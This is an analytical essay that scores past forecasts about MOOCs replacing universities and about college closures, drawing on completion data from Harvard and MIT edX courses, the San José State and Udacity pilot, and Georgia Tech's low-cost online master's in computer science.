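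Taken literally, the best-known version of the prediction was about bankruptcy, which colleges rarely declare. Horn acknowledged in 2019 that this is hard for them to do, and he has since treated "financial exigency", a formal declaration that lets a college dismiss tenured staff, as the nearest equivalent. That version also included a "maybe", and The EvoLLLution's *The Profit Prophet* compares it to saying that the Chicago Cubs may win the pennant next year.

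Restructuring is an even looser criterion for failure. Horn's examples include layoffs and cuts to academic programmes at West Virginia University and several universities in Ohio. He rightly left these out of his 2024 total. If they counted, a large share of American universities would have "failed" while still teaching and awarding degrees.

Christensen's critics did better, though not perfectly. Kelchen (2018), in *Don’t Expect a Wave of Private Nonprofit College Closures*, argued from a base rate. Of 491 small, unselective private colleges researchers singled out in 1972, only 80 closed in the next four decades. Kelchen expected non-profit closures to "only tick up slightly". They roughly doubled, from eight in 2015–16 to about 17 a year in the five years to 2022–23, but there was no wave. Kelchen also mentioned that the credit rating agency Moody's expected about 15 a year. The yearly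 counts since then, leaving out the gap in 2023, average 15.

Muehlenbeck and Pineda (2019) erred in the other direction by understating closures. Their paper for the American Council on Education, which represents colleges, was titled *Are More Colleges Closing?*, and their answer was "Probably Not". They counted 53 non-profit closures between 2015 and 2019, about the same pace as in the 1990s. NCES now counts 80 for the five academic years to 2018–19.

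Hill's scorecard shows the risk of extrapolating a trend. In April 2019, at the peak of the for-profit collapse, he judged that, with for-profits included, the trend made it seem "feasible" that 50 per cent of colleges would close by 2027. He added that closures could not continue at that rate for long, because fewer than 1,000 for-profits were left. The yearly number of closures then fell from 236 to 53.

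### What closed them

Falling enrolment is the main reason non-profit colleges close, according to Marcus, who reports that the number of college students has fallen by 2 million since 2011. In *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?*, Kelchen, Ritter and Webber (2025) found that 1,671 of the 8,633 institutions they studied closed their main campus between 1996 and 2023. The colleges that closed were smaller and relied more on tuition, which supplied 86 per cent of their revenue two years before closing, compared with 45 per cent at colleges that stayed open. Their typical operating margin was 3 per cent, compared with 9 per cent at colleges that stayed open.

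The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on private colleges and tested it against what happened. Of the 100 colleges the model ranked as most at risk, 84 closed within three years. The federal government's existing measures of financial distress picked out 47. Including changes in enrolment, staffing and revenue improved the predictions, so a college's recent trends help predict closure as well as its current position.

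Regulation matters much more for the for-profit colleges. Their revenue tripled to $46 billion between 2002 and 2011, then fell to about $20 billion by 2018. Kelchen and colleagues attribute the drop to falling enrolment, stricter rules and the collapse of some large chains. Muehlenbeck and Pineda blame Obama-era rules and tighter state oversight.

The variables that Kelchen and colleagues describe cover a college's students, staff and finances and the local economy, but not online competition. This is only weak evidence that online competition did not contribute to closures. The study makes no claim about causes, and if an online university took a small college's students, this would appear in the model only as falling enrolment. Enrolment figures also give some reason to suspect an effect. In the federal autumn counts, total enrolment fell by about 1.6 million between 2012 and 2023, while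 the number of students taking any course in person fell by about 3.9 million. Colleges that taught only on campus were therefore competing for a pool of students that shrank more than twice as fast as total enrolment. None of these studies tested whether such colleges closed more often for that reason.

There are reasons to doubt that online competition was the main cause. For-profit colleges closed fastest, and they were among the first to offer online degrees. By the Christensen Institute's own account, online universities such as Western Governors and Southern New Hampshire initially "expand the pie" by enrolling adults who would otherwise not study. If so, they had not yet taken many students from the colleges that closed.

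### Horn's defence

Horn replies that the forecast rested mainly on a broken business model rather than on technology, in which costs rise every year while colleges discount tuition to fill places, by about half for new full-time students. In the 2018 article he calls disruption "only part" of the reason for the forecast. He adds that he and Christensen never described for-profits as likely to succeed, and that in 2013 they criticised federal aid for encouraging some of them to enrol students indiscriminately.

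In his July 2013 remarks, Christensen talked mostly about money. He said colleges had competed by adding professors and buildings, which raised their costs, and now faced fewer applicants and, for the first time, real competition on price. He thought a 10 per cent fall in prices would bankrupt most traditional universities. Researchers now find several of these pressures in colleges that close.

But online teaching was part of that argument. Christensen said online universities could cut prices by 60 per cent and still make money, which made price competition so dangerous to the others. Colgate University's *Clayton Christensen delivers keynote at Colgate’s Innovation+Disruption symposium* reports that he named online learning as the technological driver that higher education had previously lacked. In 2017 he described his bet in terms of providers getting "disrupted". Audiences were right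 to understand him as predicting that the internet would close colleges.

The defence also makes the forecast too easy to confirm. Colleges close when they run out of money, so if the mechanism is "business model failure", nearly every closure supports the forecast, whether the cause was a falling birth rate, a new regulation or online competition. The more specific part of the theory did worse. Horn had assumed that struggling colleges could not shed the fixed cost of tenured staff, but *Has the demise of colleges been greatly exaggerated?* (Horn, 2021) admits that colleges cut whole departments and proved more nimble than he expected.

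### Fixing the terms first

In March 2019 Mark Zupan, the president of Alfred University in New York, offered Christensen a bet. According to Econlib (2019), Zupan would pay $1 million to Christensen's institute if at least half of all traditional universities failed or merged by 2030, and Christensen would pay Alfred the same if they did not. Newton reports in *That $1 Million Wager on the Future of Colleges and Universities* that Zupan never got a reply. The lack of a reply proves little, since few professors could afford to lose $1 million and a commenter on Econlib noted that Christensen's church disapproves of gambling. The offer was still an improvement on the forecast, because it gave a number and a date and left only "traditional" and "fail" to define. Defining those two words beforehand would have prevented most of the later argument.

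A forecast also needs a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong. Christensen and Horn could have predicted, for example, that colleges would close faster in regions where more students enrolled online, after adjusting for the number of 18-year-olds. That would have distinguished their theory from a forecast any demographer could make. Without such a prediction, a wave of for-profit closures after a regulatory crackdown looks like partial success for a theory about technology, much as the pandemic made forecasts of online study come true.

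The newest forecast has the same weakness. Huron, a consulting firm, projects that 442 of about 1,700 private non-profit colleges are "at risk" of closing or merging within ten years, up from the 370 that Bloomberg reported in September 2025. The Hechinger Report's *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing* (2026) describes the inputs, including enrolment trends, tuition revenue, debt and cash, so the mechanism is at least clear. But a college can be at risk for ten years and stay open. If all 442 closed or merged, that would average 44 a year, more than twice the pace of 2026.

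## What did the completion data show, and when?

Evidence on whether people finished MOOCs arrived within months, while forecasts about college closures took years to check. By July 2012 it was public that fewer than one in twenty of those who registered for MIT's first MOOC had passed it. Completion rates hardly improved over the next six years, and each year's new learners were less likely than the previous year's to come back for another course. Few of the people who had made bold forecasts revised them in response to these data.

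### Six years of Harvard and MIT courses

The fullest record comes from Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, who analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. Their data cover 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. Learners spent about 48 million hours in the courses, or a little under four hours per registration. That average includes the roughly half of registrants who never opened the course.

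The completion rate depends on who is counted. The next table gives five rates for the last year in the data, June 2017 to May 2018. The researchers reported the middle three, and the first and last are calculated from their supplementary tables.

| Group | Size | Passed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | about 1.72 million | 30,650 | 1.8% |
| Participants (opened the course) | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
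| Participants who said they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
| Participants who paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |
| Participants who did not pay | 934,263 | 9,329 | 1.0% |

A promoter could honestly quote 46 per cent and a critic 1.8 per cent for the same courses in the same year. People who paid were under 5 per cent of participants but about 70 per cent of those who passed. The "meant to finish" group includes only people who answered a survey, and they tend to be keener than the rest.

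| Year (June to May) | New learners | Share who registered again the next year | Completions | Rate, all participants | Rate, meant to finish | Rate, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 192,255 | 37.5% | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| 2013–14 | 755,800 | 27.2% | 60,285 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 630,992 | 23.1% | 78,085 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 1,108,858 | 11.7% | 80,495 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
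| 2016–17 | 531,213 | 10.0% | 43,726 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 499,736 | not yet known | 30,650 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that six years of investment in courses and research had produced no meaningful improvement, and the table supports their conclusion. But part of the fall in completion among all participants probably has more to do with prices than with teaching. Learners earned about 60,000 certificates in 2013–14, nearly all of them free, since only 3,003 of the people who passed had paid. By 2017–18 nearly all certificates were paid. *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017) notes that the platforms were phasing out free certificates in these years. Someone who can't get a certificate without paying has less reason to take the final exam, and completion among non-payers fell from 4.7 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

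Retention, the share of one year's new learners who register for another course in a later year, fell continuously. The article's text gives 7 per cent for the 2016–17 cohort, but the underlying numbers, 53,030 people out of 531,213, come to 10 per cent. Hill (2019) points out in *MOOCs in Decline* that the first cohort took nearly six years to shrink to a tenth of its size, while the 2016–17 cohort took only two. These figures could understate or overstate how many people kept learning, because a learner who moved to another university's course counts as lost, while one who registered again but never opened the second course counts as retained.

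Reich's explanation to EdSurge was that "there are natural moments to stop taking courses". People mostly want a credential at a few points in their lives, such as before a job search, and stop taking courses afterwards.

The most affluent countries supplied most of the growth, but not nearly all of it, which is what Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente claimed. They grouped learners by their country's rating on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. Their own table shows that yearly enrolments grew by about 2.6 million between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16, and that the top group of countries supplied 62 per cent of that growth. For certificates the share was about 75 per cent.

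Learners in the poorest countries never made up as much as 4 per cent of enrolments, and their certificate rate fell. In 2012–13 they earned certificates in 6.3 per cent of enrolments, compared with 5.2 per cent for learners in the richest countries. Five years later the rates were 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Charging for certificates probably explains some of this, since the same fee is harder to afford in a poor country.

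### Is completion the wrong measure?

In EDUCAUSE Review in June 2013, Coursera's founders, Koller and Ng, and two colleagues described a typical Coursera course of 2012. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people enrolled, and 50 to 60 per cent of them came back for the first lecture. In courses with programming or peer-graded work, 15 to 20 per cent of those who watched a lecture handed in an assignment, and about 45 per cent of those who did so passed. Roughly 5 per cent of everyone who enrolled got a certificate.

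They argued that not finishing was often reasonable. Signing up was free, the average student enrolled in four courses, and most courses demanded 5 to 15 hours a week, so nobody should expect most students to finish. They compared enrolling to borrowing a library book, which few people finish before it is due, though nobody calls that a failure. About twice as many people watched nearly all the lectures as earned a certificate. Students who drop a free MOOC also don't lose the thousands of dollars that college dropouts often do.

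Ho, Reich and colleagues (2014) called certification rates "misleading and counterproductive" in *HarvardX and MITx*, the first large report on the two universities' courses. They gave the example of Agarwal's appearance on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television show, on 24 July 2013, after which daily registrations for Harvard's courses jumped from 406 to 1,356. The number of each day's registrants who went on to earn a certificate doubled, from 12 to 24, yet the certification rate fell from 3.2 to 2.5 per cent.

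Defenders of MOOCs were right that a completion rate can fall while the benefits grow, but their argument holds only while the number of people finishing rises. At Harvard and MIT, that number peaked at 80,495 in 2015–16 and had fallen by 62 per cent two years later.

Reich (2014) tested the argument about intentions. At the start of nine Harvard courses, he asked students whether they planned to earn a certificate, and 79,525 of 290,606 registrants answered. On average, 22 per cent of those who planned to earn one did so, compared with 6 per cent of those who said they had come to browse. Among students who planned to earn a certificate, the rate ranged from 9 to 36 per cent across the courses, and half had stopped by 35 per cent of the way through. Other estimates are higher, such as the figure of about 30 per cent that *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* quotes from a report on four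 years of Harvard and MIT courses.

Leaving out people who were only browsing raises the completion rate about fourfold, but a large majority of those who wanted a certificate still didn't get one.

Payers did much better, as Koller and her colleagues had expected. In the first course to offer an identity-checked certificate, for a fee of $30 to $100, 74 per cent of payers passed, compared with 9 per cent of everyone else. However, people paid in the second or third week, after the least committed had left, so the fee partly picked out students who would have finished anyway. Among the larger group of payers at Harvard and MIT, the rate was only about half. By Koller's account, slightly more than half of American college students earned a degree within six years. People who had paid for a single MOOC were thus a little less likely to finish it than college students were to finish a degree,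 although colleges select their students and charge them far more. Commitment evidently matters a lot. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) found that 68 per cent of all students who had ever joined a MOOC-based master's degree had graduated or were still enrolled.

The library defence shows that MOOCs were worth having, but it does not support the forecasts. Nobody expects public libraries to replace universities, because most people who borrow a book on circuits do not become electrical engineers. Thrun's forecast of 10 institutions and Harden's of empty colleges required large numbers of people to complete whole programmes of study online, so completion was the right measure for testing them.

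### Could a cheap prompt help people finish?

Early trials suggested that a small push might help people who meant to finish a course but didn't. In *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, Yeomans and Reich (2017) reported that asking students to write a plan raised completion by 29 per cent among committed learners who were fluent in English. In another trial, a short writing exercise raised completion among learners in less-developed countries from 17 to 41 per cent.

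In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) then tried such exercises on a much larger scale. Between September 2016 and May 2019 they ran five of them in 247 edX courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with about 269,000 students. They randomly assigned each student who answered the opening survey to one exercise or to a control group with none. Three exercises asked students to plan ahead, for example by naming someone who would hold them to account. Another asked students to choose values that mattered to them and write about how finishing the course would reflect those values. The researchers registered their predictions before analysing the data, and they expected medium to large effects.

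None of the five exercises significantly raised completion overall. The planning exercises made students more active for the first few weeks, and then the effect faded. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), the values exercise raised completion among students from less-developed countries by almost 3 percentage points, but only in courses where those students already lagged well behind. In some courses without such a gap, it lowered their completion. The researchers also used machine learning on the first year's results to choose each student's exercise in the second year, but this worked no better than assigning exercises at random or giving none.

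Kizilcec and colleagues estimated that moving from a few courses to many can cut the average effect of such exercises by a factor of about ten. An independent set of four large trials, logged with the AEA RCT Registry, found no overall effect from a planning prompt and ruled out an improvement of more than 3 per cent. Planning may still help. Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?*, found that learners who named a time of day in their plan were more likely to finish, though only a quarter did so. This is a correlation, and it may arise because organised people write better plans.

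This also matters for costs. Automatic prompts are nearly free, but Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente describe advisers, tutors and groups of fellow students as the most effective supports, and most of those cost more.

### What was public, year by year

The first figures came out in 2012, almost as soon as the courses ended. MIT News reported in July that almost 155,000 people had registered for edX's prototype, "Circuits and Electronics", about 23,000 had tried the first problem set and 7,157 had passed. EdSurge's *First crop of MITx students* (2012) put the pass rate at 4.6 per cent and compared it with almost 14 per cent for a Stanford course. Agarwal made a different comparison: "It's as many students as might take the course in 40 years at MIT."

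At least two sceptics drew conclusions that year. Phil Hill, the consultant who later scored Christensen's forecasts, published *Four Barriers That MOOCs Must Overcome To Build a Sustainable Model* on e-Literate. In the version on downes.ca, he put completion below 10 per cent in most courses and noted that most students in the Udacity and Coursera courses analysed by then already worked in the software industry. He also listed the lack of revenue and of a credential that others would accept, and his list covers most of what later went wrong. Daniel's *Making Sense of MOOCs* reviewed completion rates in early courses at about the same time.

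Evidence of low completion became hard to miss in 2013. On 13 February Katy Jordan, a graduate student at the Open University, described a project to collect completion rates from as many courses as possible (e-Literate gives the date). Duke University's *Participation and completion of MOOCs* (2013) reports that by 1 March its writer had received the link from at least a dozen people in a week. Jordan found an average completion rate of 7.6 per cent, according to *What Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) Stakeholders Can Learn From Learning Analytics?* (2016). The same paper cites a Duke course on bioelectricity in which 350 of 12,700 registrants earned a certificate. Jordan agreed with readers that completion was an imperfect measure, but used it because providers measured it most consistently, according to e-Literate's *The Most Thorough Summary (to date) of MOOC Completion Rates*.

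In June, the first research article on the circuits course, excerpted by infoDOCKET (2013), added figures for the stages between the first problem set and the certificate. It reported that 10,547 students reached the midterm exam and 8,240 took the final. Five in six registrants had left before doing any marked work. About 31 per cent of those who tried the first problem set went on to pass. In October, Education Week (2013) reported that 238 of 21,934 students completed a writing course. *Persistence Lags in 'MOOCs' With Tougher Expectations*, in EdWeek Market Brief, reported that University of Pennsylvania researchers followed about 800,000 registered users of their university's courses and found that people were more likely to give up when the workload was heavy.

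Ho and colleagues added to a sizeable literature when they published their report on 21 January 2014. Across the first year's 17 courses, they counted 841,687 registrations and 43,196 certificates, or 5.1 per cent. Another 35,937 registrants had looked at half or more of the material without earning a certificate. Reich's test of intentions followed in December. That month, MIT Technology Review looked back at the early promises. *Emerging trends for open access learning* quotes the passage and contrasts those promises with the disappointing San José State experiment.

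Outsiders did not have the cohort data until 2019. Hill, who follows the field closely, wrote that he had previously seen no solid data on whether learners came back.

### Who changed a forecast?

In March 2012, before MIT's numbers came out, Thrun predicted that 10 institutions would survive, though he knew how many of his own students had stopped doing homework. Agarwal, Stavens, Christensen and Harden made the forecasts scored above after July 2012, by which time one large course had lost 95 per cent of its registrants, so they could have taken such losses into account. Agarwal had answered a question about that figure less than four months before he forecast credit within a year.

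One course is thin evidence, and first versions of a product are often bad, so a reasonable person in 2012 could have expected better software and teaching to raise the completion rate. No founder appears to have put a number on that expectation, but it could easily have been written as a forecast that could be scored, such as "At least 15 per cent of participants in Harvard and MIT courses will pass in 2015–16." The actual figure was 4.1 per cent.

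Koller and Ng responded to the evidence in detail, but they changed their measure of success rather than their plans. Five months after the library comparison, Koller was still promising a full university curriculum. In 2014 Christensen repeated his prediction that half of universities would fail. When EdSurge asked Agarwal about the 2019 study, he said he still believed large courses could help underserved students, but that providers could not do it without governments and employers. That condition was at least a retreat from the language of 2012. Looking back on edX's early hopes, Hill said "magic didn't happen". The companies adjusted faster than their founders' public statements did. By the end of 2013, Coursera was selling certificates and Udacity was selling corporate training.

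The people running the trials changed their minds most clearly. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that he had expected the large study of prompts to take six to nine months and make its researchers "heroes". Afterwards he said that probably no questionnaire would fix completion in every course, and Kizilcec called the experience "humbling and disheartening". It helped that they had registered their hypothesis and tested it in 247 courses, which left very little room to argue that the study had succeeded by some other definition.

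### A better early indicator

Registrations were a poor guide because they were free and rose with publicity. One television interview more than tripled Harvard's registrations in a day.

Two better measures were available inside edX, and both weakened before sign-ups did. The number of new learners at Harvard and MIT peaked at 1.1 million in the year to May 2016. Retention had already dropped from 37.5 to 27.2 per cent by May 2015, even though the catalogue was growing and a second course should have been easier to find. Some decline was to be expected as more casual users followed the first enthusiasts, so this drop alone would have justified only mild concern. But in 2015–16 participants rose by 47 per cent and completions by only 3 per cent. Anyone who saw those two figures together would have had good reason to doubt that learning was booming along with sign-ups.

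The boldest forecasts were that MOOCs would replace degrees, and neither measure quite tests them. A better test would be how many people were completing enough courses to add up to something as large as a degree. Ho and colleagues had a rough version of that number in January 2014, when newspapers were reporting figures in the millions. Of the 597,692 people who had registered for the first year's courses, 76 had earned five or more certificates. Few people could have earned that many in a year with only 17 courses on offer, so the number would have needed tracking for several years.

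## How did universities respond?

Most universities that joined the MOOC platforms did so before they knew whether people would finish the courses. A few universities refused to join. San José State and Arizona State went further and sold credit for MOOCs to people who were not their students, but neither experiment lasted. Universities kept some good videos and a way of running cheap online master's degrees. They also kept control of admissions, teaching and degrees, and the platforms became their suppliers.

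### Joining and refusing

By mid-2014 Coursera and edX had more than 150 partner universities between them, most of them in the global top 200, according to Levin. These universities probably had the least to fear, since they would be making the famous lectures that others might have to show. Levin recalls that professors feared ending up as teaching assistants for someone else's course, while trustees hoped online teaching would stop tuition rising and urged presidents to invest. The University of Virginia's brief removal of its president, Teresa Sullivan, in June 2012 was an extreme case of this pressure.

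More than 50 British universities also made MOOCs during the 2010s. Many paid substantial sums for platform access, and some set up special production teams. *Can UK universities avoid repeating past mistakes in online learning?* concludes that most never got their money back, largely because they had not agreed on why they were making the courses. Some later let their production teams fall apart, just before online degrees became a priority. The essay's example of a better outcome is the University of Michigan, which built a lasting online learning site partly on its MOOC work.

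Most American colleges did not offer MOOCs. Allen and Seaman of the Babson Survey Research Group surveyed colleges' chief academic officers, who oversee teaching, about online courses every year. The share of colleges offering a MOOC rose from 2.6 per cent in 2012 to 5 per cent in 2013 and 8 per cent in 2014. The share of officers who thought MOOCs were a sustainable way to offer courses fell from 28 per cent in 2012 to 23 per cent in 2013 and 16 per cent in 2014. The share who thought they were not sustainable rose from 26 per cent in 2012 to 51 per cent in 2014.

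Adoption tripled while confidence in MOOCs fell by almost half, so anyone who followed only the number of colleges offering them would have missed the growing doubt. Even in 2012, fewer than three in ten of the people who would have had to carry out the predicted revolution thought MOOCs could last. That figure was public at the time and was a better guide than the founders' interviews.

Amherst, a small liberal arts college in Massachusetts, turned down an invitation to join edX after its professors voted against it by about two to one in April 2013. Opponents thought huge courses did not suit a college built on small classes, and some worried about the effect on poorer colleges.

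Later that month the philosophy department at San José State published an open letter to Michael Sandel, a Harvard professor whose course on justice was on edX. Administrators had encouraged the department to teach with Sandel's course, and it refused. The philosophers feared that wealthy universities would have their own professors while students at public universities watched those professors on video. They thought purchased courses would replace professors and dismantle departments. Sandel replied that he did not want his lectures used to undermine colleagues elsewhere.

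The philosophers accepted the promoters' forecast but disagreed with them about whether it was good news. Their prediction was no more accurate than the promoters'. A decade later, Levin thought MOOCs were unlikely to replace professors in the United States or Europe any time soon.

### Credit for people outside the university

California came closest to forcing universities to accept MOOCs. Thrun often pointed out that the state had 470,000 students on waiting lists for community colleges. In March 2013 Darrell Steinberg, the leader of the state Senate, introduced Senate Bill 520, which would have made public colleges give credit for approved online courses, including commercial ones, when students could not get into a crowded class. The Senate passed the bill, but faculty groups fought it, and Steinberg shelved it that summer while the public universities and colleges expanded their own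 online courses. Had the original version become law, the state would have had a say in what counted for credit, which universities had always decided for themselves.

San José State, meanwhile, had voluntarily opened three such courses with Udacity in January 2013: remedial algebra, college algebra and elementary statistics. Each cost $150 and had no state or federal support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State online experiment sees better results* (2013). The university's lecturers wrote the material and Udacity's designers turned it into video. Udacity also supplied round-the-clock online tutoring and weekly reports on who was falling behind, far more help than a typical MOOC offered.

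Thrun told an audience in April that the pilot was "all set up to scale" and cost a tenth as much as a traditional programme (Corcoran, 2013, *Udacity's Sebastian Thrun On the Future of Education*). He also said that mentors and college credit had raised the share of students who stayed from 3 per cent to 100 per cent. The final figure for the spring was 83 per cent.

San José State had deliberately chosen students who were likely to struggle. *Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013) analysed the 213 people who stayed to the end, of whom 98 were San José State students and 115 were outsiders. The outsiders included 44 pupils from a local high school where about four in five pupils came from poor families. All 47 San José State students in remedial algebra had already failed it once.

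The next table shows the share of students who passed. Passing meant a C or better, except in remedial algebra, which was graded credit or no credit. The summer and campus figures come from *SJSU Plus* (Junn, 2013), an update by the university's provost.

| Course | San José State students, spring 2013 | Outsiders, spring 2013 | Everyone, spring 2013 | Everyone, summer 2013 | Campus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
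| Remedial algebra | 29.8% | 16.2% | 23.8% | 29.8% | 45.5% |
| College algebra | 50.0% | 17% | 25.4% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| Elementary statistics | 54.3% | 46.7% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| General psychology | not offered | not offered | not offered | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| Introductory programming | not offered | not offered | not offered | 70.4% | 67.6% |

Junn objected that this was "not an apples-to-apples comparison", because students on campus were used to college work. That is a fair objection for the online students from outside San José State. But the university's own students also did worse online in all three spring courses. For remedial algebra the comparison is reasonably even, because the 47 online students were repeating the course and the campus figure is the average for students who repeated it in the springs of 2004 to 2009. Fourteen of the 47 passed, compared with about 21 who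 would have passed at the campus rate.

Junn's argument about access was stronger. Budget cuts had ended the on-campus spring course in remedial algebra in 2009, so students who failed in the autumn would normally have had to go to a community college. A 30 per cent chance of passing online may have been better for them than that.

The best predictor of passing was how much work students handed in. Of those who submitted at least the median number of problem sets, 56 per cent passed, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Many students did not know tutoring was available. More than halfway through the semester, one lecturer received an email from a student asking how to log in to check a grade.

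In the summer Udacity and the university opened five courses to anyone, and 2,091 people enrolled. Pass rates jumped and the press reported a recovery, but the students were very different from those in the spring. Thrun, quoted in e-Literate, said that 53 per cent already held a degree or other post-secondary qualification, and 20 per cent had a master's or a doctorate. The university had also made it easier to drop out, so only 60 per cent stayed to the end. The spring pass rates leave out people who withdrew. If the summer rates do the same, and statistics lost students at the average rate, only about half of the people who started statistics passed.

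The university paused the courses for the autumn. In July its provost, Junn, and president, Qayoumi, had insisted in *SJSU Plus Announcement* (2013) that it was "firmly committed" to Udacity, and at the end of the summer Junn still planned to resume the courses in January. But the partnership ended by spring 2014, according to *Introduction to Elementary Statistics Fully Online* (Collins and Schiorring, 2017).

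San José State kept the statistics course. One of its designers won a grant from the state university system to move the videos from Udacity's platform to the system the university already used. New lecturers took over the course and taught it to the university's own students. They praised the material, but one said that not knowing the students gave him "a sense of dislocation". One of the course's designers compared the job to managing a course, and one of the new lecturers agreed. *An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership* (Woodhead, Brown and colleagues, 2017) compared statistics and psychology courses and found that the redesigned online versions had pass rates similar to those of classroom courses. The online format was therefore not the main problem with the pilot, which had combined untested courses with students who needed a lot of help.

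Arizona State University made a much bigger attempt. Its Global Freshman Academy let anyone take first-year courses online and buy credit for them, but by 2019 the university had largely closed it. According to figures quoted in *Disruption Disrupted* (Feldstein, 2019), 373,000 people enrolled, 8,090 completed a course with a C or better, about 1,750 paid for credit, and fewer than 150 went on to study for a degree at Arizona State. Only about a fifth as many people bought credit as passed a course. Most people who took these courses apparently did not want credit enough to pay for it, even from a large public university.

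### Georgia Tech's online master's

The most successful product of the MOOC years was an ordinary degree taught partly like a MOOC. In May 2013 the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose computer science department regularly ranks in the US top ten, announced an online master's in computer science with Udacity. The telecoms company AT&T contributed about $4 million, and the first students started in January 2014.

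When the degree opened, students from outside Georgia paid about $45,000 for the campus version. According to Joyner, the online version costs $540 for each of ten classes plus $300 in fees each semester, for a total of $6,900 to $8,400 depending on how long the student takes. The same professors design the online and campus courses and apply the same grading standards, and the diploma does not mention that the degree was online.

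Applicants need a bachelor's degree and some background in computer science, but they do not have to sit the usual graduate entrance exam. Georgia Tech admits everyone who meets the basic requirements, which by 2021 had meant 74 per cent of applicants, compared with about 10 per cent on campus. New students must then earn at least a B in two foundational courses within their first year, which moves much of the selection to after entry. Of everyone who had joined by summer 2021, 19 per cent left before meeting that requirement and another 13 per cent left later.

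Those figures understate dropout because they include recent entrants who had barely had time to leave. In every intake from spring 2014 to spring 2019, between 37 and 45 per cent of students had dropped out by summer 2021. These rates are much lower than for MOOCs but higher than for most campus programmes.

*Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2018) reports the degree's costs. Each course cost about $300,000 to make at first and later under $200,000. Professors earned $20,000 for creating a course and $10,000 each time they taught it, and the degree uses about one teaching assistant for every 50 students. At $540 per enrolment, about 560 enrolments would cover the original production cost of one course, but none of the teaching. The programme had net revenue of about $2 million in 2015 and had repaid the department's investment by autumn 2016.

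Enrolment in Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science grew steadily. The university's *Not Your Grandfather's Graduate Degree* gives 380 students in the first semester and 6,365 in spring 2018. Georgia Tech counted 9,030 in autumn 2019 (Georgia Tech, 2019) and 10,580 a year later, and celebrated the degree's 10,000th graduate in April 2024. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that nearly 23,000 students were taking the university's online master's courses by about then, a figure that probably includes similar degrees in analytics and cybersecurity. If computer science still had its 2020 share of two-thirds, it would have had about 15,000 of those students.

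Georgia Tech now has more students than any other institution in the state's public university system (Armesto, 2026). In October the system's board approved another online master's, in artificial intelligence, for working professionals (Georgia Tech, 2026).

### Did the degree take students from other universities?

Goodman and colleagues tested this using the first round of admissions. Georgia Tech wanted to make about 500 immediate offers, so the admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades, from highest to lowest, and stopped when there were enough offers. As a result, nobody with a grade average below 3.26 out of 4 got an immediate offer. Applicants did not know about this cut-off, and nobody had chosen it in advance.

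An applicant with a grade average of 3.27 is much like one with 3.25, so if applicants just above and just below the cutoff went on to do different things, the admission offer is the most likely reason. The admissions officer later read the remaining applications and offered some of those applicants a later start, so being just above the cutoff raised the chance of admission by about 20 percentage points rather than 100.

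The researchers then followed both groups in a national database of college enrolment. People just above the line were about 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in the online degree, so nearly everyone who got in because of the cut-off took the place. Few applicants on either side enrolled anywhere else, and those just below the line did so no more often than those just above it, as they would have if the degree had been drawing students away from other universities. The offer therefore turned about 20 of every 100 people near the line into students who would otherwise not have been studying for a degree.

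A survey of the same applicants three and a half years later found no sign that those who missed out made up for it with MOOCs, coding courses or other training, though only 38 per cent replied. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the nearly 18,000 people who applied to the online or campus version applied to both. Online applicants were 34 on average and mostly employed Americans, while campus applicants were 24 on average and mostly from India or China. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the online degree would raise the number of Americans earning a computer science master's each year by about 7 per cent.

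This evidence is convincing for the people it covers, who had GPAs close to 3.26 and applied in the first round, when almost a quarter of applicants worked for AT&T. Applicants with much better grades might have turned down other offers to attend Georgia Tech. The result also dates from a time when the degree had no close rival. By 2022, Joyner had counted more than 50 similar programmes, which could well compete with one another and with more expensive degrees. Still, the most successful descendant of the MOOC started by finding new students, which fits poorly with forecasts that it would empty other universities.

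### The degrees that followed

The University of Illinois copied the idea in 2016 with an online MBA on Coursera, at about a third of the price of its campus MBA, and a data science master's for just over $19,000. In 2017 Georgia Tech started its analytics degree with edX. In autumn 2016 more than a dozen edX partners announced "MicroMasters" programmes, each covering between a quarter and a half of a master's degree and open to anyone who paid about $1,000 for supervised exams. By the end of 2022, 20 universities were offering degrees on Coursera, 11 of them outside the United States.

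Nearly all the successful programmes were professional master's degrees, whose students already have a bachelor's degree, often have jobs and need less help than eighteen-year-olds. Feldstein doubted in 2019 that anyone knew how to make such programmes work for undergraduates, and the San José State and Arizona State results suggest why. He also thought the master's degrees should not count as MOOCs, because the Georgia Tech experiment was about low prices and was never open to everyone.

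### How universities absorbed MOOCs

MOOC companies needed academic credit, accreditation, public money and the power to choose students. Universities had all four, so the companies had to work for universities instead of bypassing them.

In April 2013 Thrun said that 350 companies were interested in the CVs of Udacity students and that he had yet to find an employer who refused its badges. He saw students as the bigger obstacle, because they cared about staying within the "for-credit, existing system". If so, a company that wanted students to pay needed to offer credit, and only colleges could award it.

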